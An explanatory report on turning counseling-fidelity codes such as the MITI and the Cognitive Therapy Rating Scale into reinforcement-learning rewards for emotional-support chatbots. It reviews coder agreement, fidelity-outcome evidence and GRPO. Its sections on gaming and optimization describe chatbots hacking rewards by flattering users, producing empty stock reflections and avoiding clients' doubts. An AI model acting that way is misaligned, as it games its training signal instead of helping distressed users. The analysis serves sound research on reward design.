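# Counseling-fidelity codes as reward signals for emotional-support dialogue

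## What fidelity codes measure and how a code becomes a reward

Emotional-support chatbots hold written conversations with people who are distressed, lonely or stuck on a hard decision. Most now run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce the next words of a conversation. Developers often tune these models further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies, some procedure scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy.

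A developer has to decide what the score should track. An outcome reward scores what happens to the user, such as lower distress or a better mood. Because mood can't be observed directly in a chat, developers use a mood proxy, a measurable stand-in such as an emotion score for the user's next message or a rating at the end of the chat. A process reward scores what the counselor says or does against a standard of good practice, regardless of how the user feels about it.

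A mood proxy and a fidelity code can favor different replies to the same message. Suppose a man who wants to drink less writes that he finished a bottle of wine last night, after promising himself a week without any, and that he is disgusted with himself. One reply says that everybody slips, that he is doing great and that he should be kind to himself today. Another says that breaking the promise seems to hurt more than the hangover, and asks what the hour before the first glass was like. A mood proxy would probably favor the first reply, because he is likely to feel a little better after reading it. An observer trained to rate counseling skill would give the first reply almost no credit and would credit the second for a reflection and an open question, though neither score measures whether he drinks less next month.

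Psychotherapy researchers already have standards of this kind because, in a trial of a talking treatment, they have to show that the therapists actually delivered the treatment. They record sessions and have trained observers label or rate what the therapist says. These labels and ratings are called fidelity codes. Several research groups have now turned them into rewards for chatbots. Nearly all of the evidence comes from short conversations with simulated clients (language models that play the person seeking help), so it shows only indirectly what would happen with people.

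### Motivational interviewing and the MITI

The codes that developers have borrowed most readily come from motivational interviewing (MI), a counseling method that helps people resolve mixed feelings about change by drawing out their own reasons. Counselors use it for smoking, drinking, diet, exercise and the management of long-term illness. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, describe four tasks that an MI counselor works through: engaging, focusing, evoking and planning. Evoking is the most distinctive. The counselor first brings out both sides of the client's ambivalence and then strengthens the side that favors change. The field has names for the two sides. In CASAA's *Revision for Client Language Coding* (2008), language that moves toward change is change talk and language that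 moves away from it is sustain talk. (CASAA is the Center on Alcoholism, Substance Abuse, and Addictions at the University of New Mexico, where much of this coding work began.)

Most of the technique is disciplined listening. A counselor asks open questions, affirms the client's strengths, summarizes, and above all reflects what the client has just said. A simple reflection restates it, while a complex reflection adds meaning or feeling that the client implied.

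The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) is the usual instrument for checking whether a counselor practices motivational interviewing well. Under the *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015), a coder listens to a random 20-minute segment of a session and produces global scores and behavior counts.

A global score is a single number from 1 to 5 for the whole segment. The coder gives four of them, starting each at 3 and moving up or down based on an overall impression. Cultivating Change Talk measures how actively the counselor encourages the client's own language in favor of the change. Softening Sustain Talk measures how far the counselor avoids lingering on the reasons for leaving things as they are. Partnership measures how far the counselor treats the client as an equal who holds much of the relevant expertise.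 Empathy measures how well the counselor grasps the client's point of view and shows it. Moyers and colleagues explicitly separate empathy from sympathy, warmth and support, so a kind counselor who misunderstands the client scores low on Empathy.

The manual defines ten behavior counts: Giving Information, Persuade, Persuade with Permission, Question, Simple Reflection, Complex Reflection, Affirm, Seeking Collaboration, Emphasizing Autonomy and Confront. Coders assign these codes to volleys, which are uninterrupted stretches of counselor speech. A volley can receive several codes, but each only once. It can receive only one reflection code, which is Complex if any reflection in the volley is complex. For a client who is angry about a third speeding ticket in the family, "You're furious about this" counts as simple and "This is the last straw for you" as complex. Coders who cannot decide record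 a Simple Reflection.

From these marks the coder computes summary scores, and the manual suggests a "fair" and a "good" level for four of them.

| Summary score | Calculation | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | (Cultivating Change Talk + Softening Sustain Talk) / 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Relational | (Partnership + Empathy) / 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Share of complex reflections | complex / (simple + complex) | 40% | 50% |
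| Reflection-to-question ratio | all reflections / questions | 1:1 | 2:1 |

Two more totals have no threshold because Moyers and colleagues had no data to set one. MI-adherent behavior is the sum of Seeking Collaboration, Affirm and Emphasizing Autonomy, and MI non-adherent behavior is the sum of Persuade and Confront.

The MITI manual bases the thresholds it sets on expert opinion, without normative or validity data, and advises using them only alongside other information. An appendix says there is enough empirical evidence to keep the levels for complex reflections and for the reflection-to-question ratio, but does not cite that evidence there. *Virtual Standardized Patients vs Academic Training for Learning Motivational Interviewing Skills*, a randomized trial of training methods in the US Department of Veterans Affairs and the military, treated the MITI as the criterion standard for practitioner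 skill but still described the cut points as expert opinion. A developer who rewards a chatbot for reaching 50% complex reflections or a 2:1 ratio is therefore training it toward an expert rule of thumb.

### Ten lines, coded

The man with the wine bottle can serve as a worked example. The change goal is to drink less, and each speaker has five lines. The MITI has no codes for client speech, so the coding sheet below only summarizes his lines.

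| | What the client has just told the counselor | The counselor's reply | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He promised himself a week without wine and drank a bottle last night. | "You set yourself a limit, and last night you went past it." | Simple Reflection |
| 2 | His daughter saw the bottle this morning and did not say a word. | "Her silence was harder to take than a telling-off. What went through your mind?" | Complex Reflection; Question |
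| 3 | He is turning into his own father and does not want her to remember him like that. | "You can see how this ends if nothing changes." | Complex Reflection |
| 4 | But the evening is the only time he gets to switch off. | "What else has helped you switch off, even a little?" | Question |
| 5 | Running used to, and he has thought about starting again on weeknights. | "You've been thinking about weeknight runs. Whether you try it, and when, is up to you." | Simple Reflection; Emphasizing Autonomy |

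The tally is two simple reflections, two complex ones and two questions. The share of complex reflections is 2 / (2 + 2), or 50%, and the reflection-to-question ratio is 4 / 2, or 2:1. Both are exactly at the threshold for "good".

A worse version of this conversation changes two of the counselor's lines. In row 3 he asks how old the daughter is, and in row 5 he tells the client that running would do him far more good than wine and that he should go tomorrow. Row 3 is now coded as a Question. Row 5 is coded as Persuade, which raises the non-adherent total from zero to one. One simple and one complex reflection remain against three questions, so the ratio of reflections to questions falls to 2:3, well under "fair". The share of complex reflections stays at 50% because the edit removed one reflection of each type.

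Two different edits to the original exchange move the numbers in the opposite direction. In row 1, the counselor now gives a complex reflection, saying that breaking the promise hurt more than the hangover. In row 4, he replaces his question with another complex reflection, saying that the wine is the one thing that lets the day end.

| Version | Simple | Complex | Questions | Share complex | Reflections to questions |
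|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2:1 |
| Fact-finding question and advice | 1 | 1 | 3 | 50% | 0.67:1 |
| Two more complex reflections | 1 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 5:1 |

The last version scores much better than the other two, but in it the counselor never asks the question that brought up running, and he lends weight to the client's argument for keeping the wine. In the manual, Moyers and colleagues mark a very similar reflection, about how hard daily blood-sugar tests are, as lowering Softening Sustain Talk. That is a global score, though, and for sessions of two to five minutes they suggest using only the behavior counts. Most chatbot experiments are about that short, so the rating that would catch this fault is hard to apply to them.

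With only ten lines, a single doubtful label can also change the scores. Under the manual, a coder may label a restatement of negative facts as either a Reflection or a Confront, depending on tone of voice and context, and should leave it uncoded if still unsure. Row 1 restates a failure, and a written chat has no tone of voice. If the coder leaves that row uncoded, the share of complex reflections rises from 50% to 67% and the ratio drops from 2:1 to 1.5:1.

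Each chatbot reply is one volley, and a volley can earn at most one reflection and one question, so the reflection-to-question ratio is the number of replies that contain a reflection divided by the number that contain a question. A chatbot can reach 2:1 only if it asks questions in half of its replies or fewer. One that ends every message with a question, as many do, cannot get above 1:1, however good its reflections are.

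Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale. They prompted a chatbot to be persuasive and confrontational about smoking, deliberately violating MI principles, and ran it against simulated smokers built from 83 real client profiles. GPT-5.2 played both counselor and client and coded the conversations. The chatbot's reflections were still complex 65% of the time with one type of simulated client and 68% with the other, well above the "good" line. The violations did show up in other measures. Its reflection-to-question ratio was 0.26 and 0.17 with the two client types, respectively, and it averaged 18.5 and 12.5 persuading or confronting statements per conversation.

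The reflection-to-question ratio was also an unreliable guide to success among the competent chatbots. With the stricter of the two simulated clients, a general MI chatbot had a ratio of 0.90 and brought 23% of conversations to the intended end, a commitment to a next step. A chatbot designed for the evoking task had a ratio of 0.63 and succeeded in 99%. This gap overstates the evoking chatbot's advantage, since it received the simulator's own state signals while it ran, but the chatbot with the lower ratio still succeeded more often. Zhu and colleagues conclude that more complex reflections, or more reflections per question, may not always mean better counseling.

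### What the MITI leaves out and what it presupposes

The MITI is a shorter instrument derived from the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code, or MISC. *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, by Houck, Moyers and colleagues, has a coder go through the recording three times, first without stopping to make the global ratings, then to divide the talk into utterances, and finally to code every counselor and client utterance. One of the seven global ratings concerns the client's self-exploration. According to CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code v. 2.1*, coders using the version before it struggled to keep track of 18 counselor codes and seven client codes in a single pass.

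The MITI is quick to use because it does not code the client's behavior. *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, CASAA's web page for the instrument, acknowledges that its brevity excludes client change talk and other process variables. Two of the four global scores concern how the counselor handles change talk and sustain talk, but coders are supposed to judge only the handling, and Moyers and colleagues warn against penalizing counselors whose clients offer no change talk. A reward based on the MITI is therefore a process reward, with no direct information about whether the client moved toward change.

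In practice, a counselor's score can also depend on how the client behaves. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the confrontational chatbot scored 3.94 out of 5 on Cultivating Change Talk with an easygoing simulated client and 1.06 with a client that revealed its motives only to skilled questioning, although the chatbot's instructions were the same in both conditions. The easygoing client offered reasons for change whatever the chatbot did, and the automated rater seems to have credited the chatbot for them. Training a chatbot on such a score in simulation therefore partly rewards it for having an easygoing client.

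The MITI's assumptions may matter more for emotional support than its omissions. Coders must know the change goal before they start, and the goal must be a behavior. "Making a decision" and "becoming a better person" do not qualify, because with such goals coders cannot reliably tell which statements count as change talk. Moyers and colleagues also consider the MITI of limited value when the counselor does not want to steer the client in any direction, or when the session consists only of engaging and focusing.

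Many conversations with a support chatbot have no target behavior, such as those with someone whose mother died in the spring or someone who wants company at two in the morning. Under the manual, the Partnership and Empathy scores and the counts of questions, reflections, and adherent or non-adherent behavior can still inform an assessment of nondirective listening in these conversations, but the other half of the global scores do not apply. The scheme also gives no credit for plain comfort. Telling somebody that quitting is really hard is "support", which version 4 no longer codes, and "You did great!" is not coded because it names nothing specific about the person.

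The MITI is a better fit for chatbots that coach people toward a concrete behavior. Jörke, Vainio and colleagues (2025) hired trained human coders to apply it to sessions between *GPTCoach*, a physical-activity coach built on GPT-4, and 16 volunteers, one of the few cases with real people. The coach used MI-consistent or neutral behaviors 93% of the time. It achieved this through prompting, without reward training, and it had the clear goal of getting people to exercise more.

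### How well coders agree

A reward can be no steadier than the judgments it copies. Researchers usually measure agreement between coders with the intraclass correlation for scores and counts, or with Cohen's kappa for labels. Kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. For a rare label, it can be very low even when coders agree on nearly every line, because two people who almost never use a label will agree on most lines by chance.

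Moyers, Rowell and colleagues (2016), in *The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Code (MITI 4)*, tested the fourth version on 50 session tapes and found good to excellent reliability for all measures except Emphasizing Autonomy and the share of complex reflections. The second exception should worry reward designers, because distinguishing simple from complex reflections is among the most tempting parts of the manual to automate.

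Good agreement also takes a lot of work. In *Correspondence between practitioners' self-assessment and independent motivational interviewing treatment integrity ratings*, the Swedish coders each completed 120 hours of training, met weekly for group coding, and twice a year double-coded 12 randomly chosen recordings. With the older MITI 3.1, their agreement was good to excellent on all but two variables, where it was fair. Without such upkeep, agreement can be poor. A cluster-randomized trial of a prevention program, *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings*, dropped all five global ratings of an earlier version of the MITI from its analysis because its raters agreed too little, and kept only the counts. Dunn and colleagues (2014) conclude in *Should We Trust our Judgments about the Proficiency of Motivational Interviewing Counselors?* that confidence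 in a verdict of "proficient" varies with how reliable the ratings are.

Language models now do some of this coding. In *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention*, Cardozo, Brown and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with two certified MI practitioners on 72 messages that counselors wrote in two Spanish-language practice sessions with a simulated adolescent. Agreement between the model and the humans was high for giving information (κ = 0.91) and reasonable for open questions (0.66 to 0.69) and affirmations (0.66 to 0.77), but it was 0.00 for complex reflections. A sample of 72 messages is likely to contain few complex reflections, so the zero may reflect their rarity as much as the model's ability. On a separate 21-item checklist of whether the counselor had followed the program's steps, the model agreed with one of the humans more (κ = 0.67) than the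 two humans agreed with each other (0.53).

Across these studies, coders of either kind fairly consistently agree more on what is visible in the sentence, such as a question mark or a plain fact, than on what the client meant, which they must infer.

### The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale

The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) measures how skillfully a therapist delivers cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which helps people notice and test the thoughts that feed their distress. A rater listens to a session and scores the therapist from 0 to 6 on each of eleven skills, for a maximum total of 66. Four are general counseling skills: understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration, and asking for feedback. Three concern running the session: setting an agenda, pacing, and assigning homework. The other four are specific to CBT: guided discovery, focusing on key thoughts and behaviors,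 having a strategy for change, and applying cognitive-behavioral techniques.

The CTRS differs from the MITI in two ways that matter for rewards. It has no tallies, so every item is a judgment. Most of its items also make sense only over a whole session, since nobody can rate pacing or homework from one reply.

### From a code to a training signal

A fidelity code starts as a mark on a human coder's sheet, and it takes four steps to become a training signal.

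Turning a fidelity code into a reward involves annotated data and an automatic coder. The annotated data are transcripts in which trained people have labeled each counselor utterance, or rated each session, by the rules of the manual. The automatic coder does the same for new text. It can be a classifier, which learns the labels from the annotated examples, or an LLM judge, a language model prompted with a rubric. Cardozo and colleagues point out that classifiers usually need large labeled collections, while a language model can work from instructions alone. They gave theirs definitions of each category, rules for telling similar categories apart, and guidance on ambiguous lines. An automatic coder whose output serves as the training reward is called a reward model.

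In the third step, the developer turns the codes into a numerical reward. The reward for a reply can be 1 if the classifier labels it a complex reflection and 0 otherwise, or it can be the classifier's probability for that label. Session scores, such as a reflection-to-question ratio or an average CTRS rating, are closer to how clinicians use the instruments, but they give the training algorithm a single number for perhaps twenty replies, with no indication of which replies raised or lowered it.

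The last step changes the policy. Many recent systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy writes a group of replies to the same conversation so far, and the reward model scores each of them. GRPO then computes an advantage A for every reply i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

rᵢ is the reward of that reply, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of the words in replies with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others, and it limits how far the policy can move in one update.

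If one of four replies earns a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the first reply gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the policy gets no push. Because only differences within the group count, a phrase that the classifier labels as a complex reflection will get a strong push the first time it appears among ordinary replies, whether or not it fits what the person has written.

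### Two expectations about gaming

Reward hacking means raising the reward score without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or while harming it. A model can do this without intending to, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including empty replies if they score as well as good ones.

If the reward uses the user's mood as a proxy for good support, the obvious way to game it is to please the user. Flattery, agreement and reassurance lift a mood at once, and so does avoiding a painful subject. People who favor process rewards expect them to prevent this, because a reward based on what the counselor says doesn't rise just because the user is pleased. The MITI seems very well suited to this, as it gives no credit for cheerleading and scores empathy separately from warmth.

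Process rewards may instead create new ways to game the score by exploiting how the coder judges a conversation. Counselors can produce the form of a skill without its substance, and the MITI manual has rules against crediting this. Affirmations usually stop counting after the first two or three. A reflection that merely sets up a question earns no code. A rote "what do you think of that?" may not count as Seeking Collaboration, and perfunctory requests for permission should lower the Partnership rating. To apply these rules, the coder has to judge whether the counselor is sincere, often from tone of voice, and remember the rest of the conversation. A classifier that reads one reply at a time doesn't have access to either. The manual also has a gap that Moyers and colleagues knowingly accept. A counselor can score high on Softening Sustain Talk when the client never voices any, which they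 admit can produce "occasional dubiously high ratings". These ratings are an occasional nuisance with human counselors, but a policy under training could learn to get them routinely by avoiding the client's doubts.

Caution is also warranted even without gaming, because therapists with higher codes may not have clients who do better. Researchers can test for gaming itself. If process rewards close the old route to gaming without opening new ones, human coders who had no part in building the reward should rate the trained chatbot higher by about as much as the reward rose. If the chatbot has instead learned to game the coder, the reward will climb while those ratings stall, and the chatbot's replies will become more alike.

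## Human therapists rated on these codes: do higher scores help clients?

A process reward is useful only if the process it rewards helps clients. For decades, psychotherapy researchers have checked whether clients of higher-rated human therapists do better. On average, these clients do slightly better or no better, depending partly on the rating used.

### The causal chain in motivational interviewing

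Motivational interviewing (MI) has an unusually explicit theory of how a counselor's skill changes a client's behavior. What MI researchers call the technical hypothesis is that skilled questions and reflections lead the client to argue aloud for change, which makes the client more likely to change. The review *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* traces this to the hypothesis that people are more readily persuaded by what they hear themselves say. MI researchers also have a relational hypothesis, which is that the counselor's empathy and MI Spirit predict change. MI Spirit is a global rating of how far the counselor works as a partner and draws out the client's own motives.

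Early studies made the chain plausible. In 1993 Miller, Benefield and Tonigan found that confrontational counselors met more resistance in alcohol treatment than client-centered ones. In 2003 Amrhein and colleagues found that clients' statements of commitment late in a session predicted who had responded to treatment a year later. Trials since then clearly support the efficacy of MI as a whole. The evidence for the separate links in the chain is less clear, as Pace, Dembe and colleagues (2017) observe in *A Multivariate Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process and Outcome*, which pools 19 studies with 2,614 participants.

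Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2018) tested every link in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*. Their first meta-analysis, in 2014, covered 12 studies and supported five of seven links. This one covers 36 studies with 3,025 participants, most of them drinkers or drug users who had not sought treatment. The average session lasted 42 minutes. Magill and colleagues obtained raw correlations from the original researchers for 34 of the 36 samples, so selective reporting is less of a worry than usual.

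They report each link as a pooled correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other. "Later behavior" in the table is a risk behavior such as drinking, so a negative correlation is good for the client.

| Link | Measures compared | r | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill to client talk | Number of MI-consistent skills; number of change-talk statements | 0.55 | 25 |
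| | Number of MI-consistent skills; number of sustain-talk statements | 0.40 | 23 |
| | Number of MI-inconsistent behaviors; number of sustain-talk statements | 0.16 | 23 |
| | Share of skills that are MI-consistent; share of change talk | 0.11 | 22 |
| | Share of complex reflections; share of change talk | 0.05 | 21 |
| | Reflection-to-question ratio; share of change talk | 0.03 (not significant) | 22 |
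| Client talk to later behavior | Number of change-talk statements | −0.01 (not significant) | 24 |
| | Number of sustain-talk statements | 0.19 | 24 |
| | Share of change talk | −0.16 | 23 |
| Relationship to later behavior | Empathy | −0.04 (not significant) | 21 |
| | MI Spirit | −0.04 (not significant) | 21 |

The largest figure, 0.55, comes from raw counts, which rise with session length. A counselor will make more reflections and hear more change talk in an hour than in fifteen minutes. The same skills were also associated with more sustain talk, contrary to the theory. When Magill and colleagues compared proportions, which don't rise with session length, the correlation between skill and change talk fell to 0.11, which explains about 1% of the variation.

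The two MITI ratios for reflections did even worse. The share of complex reflections was barely related to the share of change talk, and the reflection-to-question ratio was not reliably related to it.

If technique works only through what the client says, its correlation with later behavior should be roughly the correlation between technique and client speech times the correlation between client speech and later behavior. For the share of MI-consistent skills, that is 0.11 × 0.16, or about 0.02 in the helpful direction. For complex reflections it is below 0.01. These estimates are rough because technique may also work in other ways, and Magill and colleagues conclude that more must be happening in sessions than the theory specifies.

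The second link also depends on what kind of talk the coder counts. Baer and colleagues recorded 54 sessions with homeless adolescents who used alcohol or drugs. Statements that the adolescent did not want to change or could not were rare, at about 0.6 per five minutes, but strongly predicted less abstinence one and three months later. Statements of commitment predicted nothing, although they had been the best predictor in Amrhein's study. Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley (2019), in *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, pooled studies of addictive behavior and concluded that some subtypes of change talk and sustain talk predict outcome better than others.

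Session totals also don't show what each reflection was about. In *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence*, researchers coded 66 sessions with patients with schizophrenia, statement by statement. Patients usually responded with change talk when the therapist reflected their willingness to take the medication, and with sustain talk when the therapist reflected their unwillingness. Questions about not taking the medication drew sustain talk 58% of the time and change talk 8%. Affirmations and statements that emphasized the patient's control, both of which the MITI credits as MI-adherent, drew a neutral reply about 90% of the time. A classifier that only separates simple from complex reflections would reward reflections of willingness and unwillingness equally.

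### Adherence and competence in other therapies

Most research on fidelity and outcome concerns other treatments. It usually distinguishes adherence, which is how far a therapist does what the treatment manual prescribes, from competence, which is how skillfully the therapist does it. Counting reflections is closer to measuring adherence, and a CTRS rating is closer to measuring competence.

Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist Adherence/Competence and Treatment Outcome*, reviewed 36 studies across several kinds of therapy. The average correlation with outcome was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither differed significantly from zero. They thought adherence and competence may play little role in symptom change, but cautioned against relying too heavily on the averages because the studies differed so much.

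Later reviews are somewhat more favorable. Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues (2014) pooled seven studies of CBT and found a correlation of 0.24 between competence and outcome (0.38 for depression), but no significant correlation between adherence and outcome. For children and adolescents, Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019) found a correlation of about 0.10 between adherence and outcome. They found no significant correlation for competence, but had only nine studies of it.

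*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) is the largest update, with 62 studies. It adds a third rating, integrity, which is meant to combine adherence, competence and a clear difference from other treatments. It also separates studies that used hierarchical analyses from those that used simple ones. Only hierarchical analyses account for the fact that some therapists get better results than others whatever technique they use, which means that patients of the same therapist are not independent observations.

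| Rating | Simple analysis: r (95% interval) | Hierarchical analysis: r (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.16), 37 samples | 0.04 (−0.18 to 0.25), 8 samples |
| Competence | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.26), 32 samples | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.21), 7 samples |
| Integrity | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.23), 4 samples | 0.23 (0.01 to 0.43), 3 samples |

Competence appears to be linked to better client outcomes in the simple analyses but has almost no link to them in the hierarchical ones. The ratings may partly reflect which therapists are generally good, but the hierarchical estimate rests on only 517 patients and its interval includes both zero and 0.17. Integrity is linked to better outcomes in both types of analysis. Power and colleagues treat that finding as preliminary because it comes from seven samples and the original researchers defined integrity in different ways.

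The averages also combine treatments with very different results. The correlation between competence and outcome was strongest for anxiety disorders, at 0.34, and for cognitive therapy. It was negative in treatments for substance use and addiction, the source of most MI research. Power and colleagues did not directly compare these subgroups, and they suggest that problem type and therapy type may be confounded. Still, the evidence gives a developer more reason to reward CBT competence than MI technique.

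One of the most favorable studies is also from CBT. In *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* (Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues, 2012), five trained raters scored two videotaped sessions per patient on a competence scale written for that disorder, and other assessors rated the patients' improvement. Competence strongly predicted outcome, with standardized coefficients of 0.79 for overall improvement and 0.59 for social anxiety symptoms. A scale written for one disorder may detect skills that a general one misses, but coefficients this far above the pooled average, from a single trial, probably overstate the effect.

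### A diabetes trial, measure by measure

All of these studies measured therapists' scores without changing them, so therapists with high scores may also have had easier caseloads or been more gifted. A trial that randomizes counselors to training in a method gives better evidence on whether raising scores would help clients.

*Assessing treatment fidelity and contamination in a cluster randomised controlled trial* covers such a trial in people with type 2 diabetes. A cluster-randomized trial assigns whole groups, such as all the patients of one clinic, to a treatment, which makes patients in one arm less likely to receive the other arm's methods. Nurses trained in MI and CBT skills delivered the intervention sessions. The other arm was an attention control, which gives patients contact with a professional without the techniques being tested. Coders rated sessions from both arms with an earlier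 version of the MITI.

| MITI measure | Control | Intervention | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit, mean of 1 to 5 | 2.63 | 4.03 | < .001 |
| Empathy, mean of 1 to 5 | 3.40 | 4.23 | < .001 |
| MI-adherent share of behaviors, median | 21.4% | 63.4% | < .001 |
| Open questions as a share of questions, median | 23.1% | 46.5% | < .001 |
| Complex reflections as a share of reflections, median | 55.6% | 53.8% | .90 |
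| Reflection-to-question ratio, median | 0.50 | 0.44 | .58 |

The trained nurses came across as more collaborative and empathic than the control arm, asked open questions about twice as often, and behaved in MI-adherent ways about three times as often. These differences did not show up in either reflection ratio. The control arm's median share of complex reflections was already above the current manual's 50% threshold for "good". Both arms asked about two questions for every reflection, well short of the manual's 1:1 threshold for "fair".

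A chatbot reward based on these two ratios would have scored the two groups of nurses equally. Apart from the adherent share, the global ratings for spirit and empathy showed the effect of training most clearly, but Magill and colleagues found no reliable link between those ratings and later behavior.

The fidelity ratings cover what the nurses said, not patients' blood sugar. Jansink, Braspenning and colleagues (2013), in *No identifiable Hb1Ac or lifestyle change after a comprehensive diabetes programme*, measured blood sugar in another cluster-randomized trial, in 58 Dutch general practices. The 940 patients were overweight and had type 2 diabetes, with an HbA1c (a blood marker of average sugar levels over the previous two to three months) above 7%. The nurses received training in MI and agenda-setting with patients, along with a care protocol, reminders and feedback. The trial found no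 identifiable change in HbA1c or lifestyle.

That result does not show that MI skill is useless in diabetes. The training was one part of a package, and a null result could mean either that the nurses' way of talking did not change enough or that it changed and the patients' blood sugar did not respond. Distinguishing between these explanations requires fidelity ratings and blood tests from the same trial.

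### Why a weak correlation may hide a useful skill

Researchers offer several reasons why a skill that helps clients could still correlate weakly with outcome. Each has some evidence, and the size of the likely correction to the correlation can be estimated.

The most common reason is restricted range. Clinical trials select, train and supervise their therapists, so nearly all of them are good, and a correlation is hard to detect when scores vary little. The average empathy rating in the studies that Magill and colleagues pooled was 4.3 out of 5. In *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of CBT for anxious young people, every therapist's average was above the researchers' minimum for adequate adherence and competence. Ratings can be much lower outside the MI arm of a trial, as in the diabetes trial, where the control arm averaged 2.63 on spirit.

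A standard formula estimates what the correlation would be with a wider range:

r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)

Here r is the observed correlation and u is how many times larger the spread of ratings would be in ordinary practice. If u were 2, the competence correlation would rise from 0.17 to 0.33, and the correlation for empathy in MI would rise from 0.04 to 0.08. Restricted range could hide a moderate effect of competence, but correcting for it wouldn't make the empathy correlation strong.

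Studies with more varied therapists loosely fit this account. DeVargas (2018), in *Motivational Interviewing and the Family Check-Up*, applied the MITI 4 to feedback sessions with 134 young adults. The four therapists differed significantly, and their overall fidelity was only fair. Several indicators of adherence predicted less risky behavior afterwards, and change talk predicted lower marijuana use. With only four therapists, though, adherence is hard to separate from other differences between them. However, clients who explored their situation more deeply, which MI coders count in a session's favor, later used more marijuana and had more sexual partners.

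Restricted range would also matter if skill affects outcomes mainly at a threshold. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* reports that Branson and colleagues found no linear relationship between CBT competence and outcome, but that patients did best with the top 10% of therapists and worst with the bottom 10%. If that pattern is general, a developer would gain from keeping a chatbot out of the bottom 10% but could not count on much gain from improvements in the middle.

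Another reason is that therapists may work harder, and use more of the prescribed techniques, with clients who are not improving, which would make technique look useless or even harmful. Some findings fit this explanation. In drug counseling, Barber and colleagues found that a medium level of adherence went with the best outcomes, and in a separate study, that adherence mattered more when the relationship between therapist and client was weak.

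But adaptation can also push the correlation up. A cooperative client makes a therapist look skilled and is likely to recover anyway. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, an easygoing simulated client raised even a confrontational chatbot's rating. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* likewise notes that patients and sessions influence how human therapists behave, so raters need several sessions to score competence reliably. Client difficulty can therefore bias the correlation in either direction, and removing its influence would not necessarily reveal a larger benefit.

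Unreliable ratings, on the other hand, usually weaken a correlation:

r observed = r true × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the outcome measure)

If the reliabilities were 0.6 and 0.8, plausible values chosen only for illustration, the observed correlation would be about 69% of the true one. An observed 0.17 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.25, and 0.04 to about 0.06. Magill and colleagues checked for this problem by removing the studies whose coders agreed poorly, and the correlation between empathy and outcome stayed at −0.04.

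That check covers disagreement about a single session, but the larger problem is that one session may not represent the whole treatment. In the studies that Power and colleagues reviewed, raters scored about a third of the sessions on average. Nearly all of the MI studies coded only the first or second session and compared those scores with clients' behavior up to about a year later.

Correcting for unreliable ratings and assuming a range twice as wide raises the empathy correlation from 0.04 to about 0.12, or a little over 1% of the variation in outcome. With reasonable corrections, the evidence for CBT competence looks fairly good, but the evidence for the relational ratings in MI does not. The reflection-to-question ratio has hardly any correlation to correct.

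### From correlation to optimization

Even if a fidelity score correlated well with client outcomes, that would not show that training a model to maximize the score would help clients, because the correlation describes therapists who were not trying to maximize it.

Even if the correlation between score and outcome stayed the same during training, its weakness would limit the gain. The highest-scoring session out of a hundred is about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the score. If the score correlates with outcome at 0.17, the expected gain in outcome is 0.17 × 2.5, or about 0.4 standard deviations. Complex reflections correlate with change talk at 0.05, so the expected gain in change talk is about 0.1 standard deviations, and change talk is only weakly tied to behavior.

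Optimization usually makes things worse than this, because some parts of a score are easier to raise than others. For example, a score might be the sum of two unrelated parts, real understanding of the client (q) and the form that coders reward (g). Suppose understanding varies more than form among human therapists, with a standard deviation of 1 for q and 0.5 for g. The score then correlates with understanding at 1/√1.25, or 0.89, which is better than most tests in psychology. On this evidence, a developer would expect each extra point of score to bring 0.8 points of understanding.

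Now suppose a policy trains on the score. It can learn form quickly, by using stock openings such as "it sounds like part of you", but understanding only slowly. If form rises by 3 points and understanding by 0.5, the score rises by 3.5. Based on the correlation among therapists, we would expect understanding to have risen by 2.8 points, more than five times the real gain. The correlation of 0.89 was accurate for therapists but is misleading for the policy, because nobody in the original sample had relied on form that heavily.

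Training can also lead the policy to behave in ways for which there are no human data. Hardly any therapist reflects constantly and never asks anything, but a policy rewarded for the reflection-to-question ratio could easily learn to do so. The finding that medium adherence sometimes works best suggests that even a helpful technique can be overdone.

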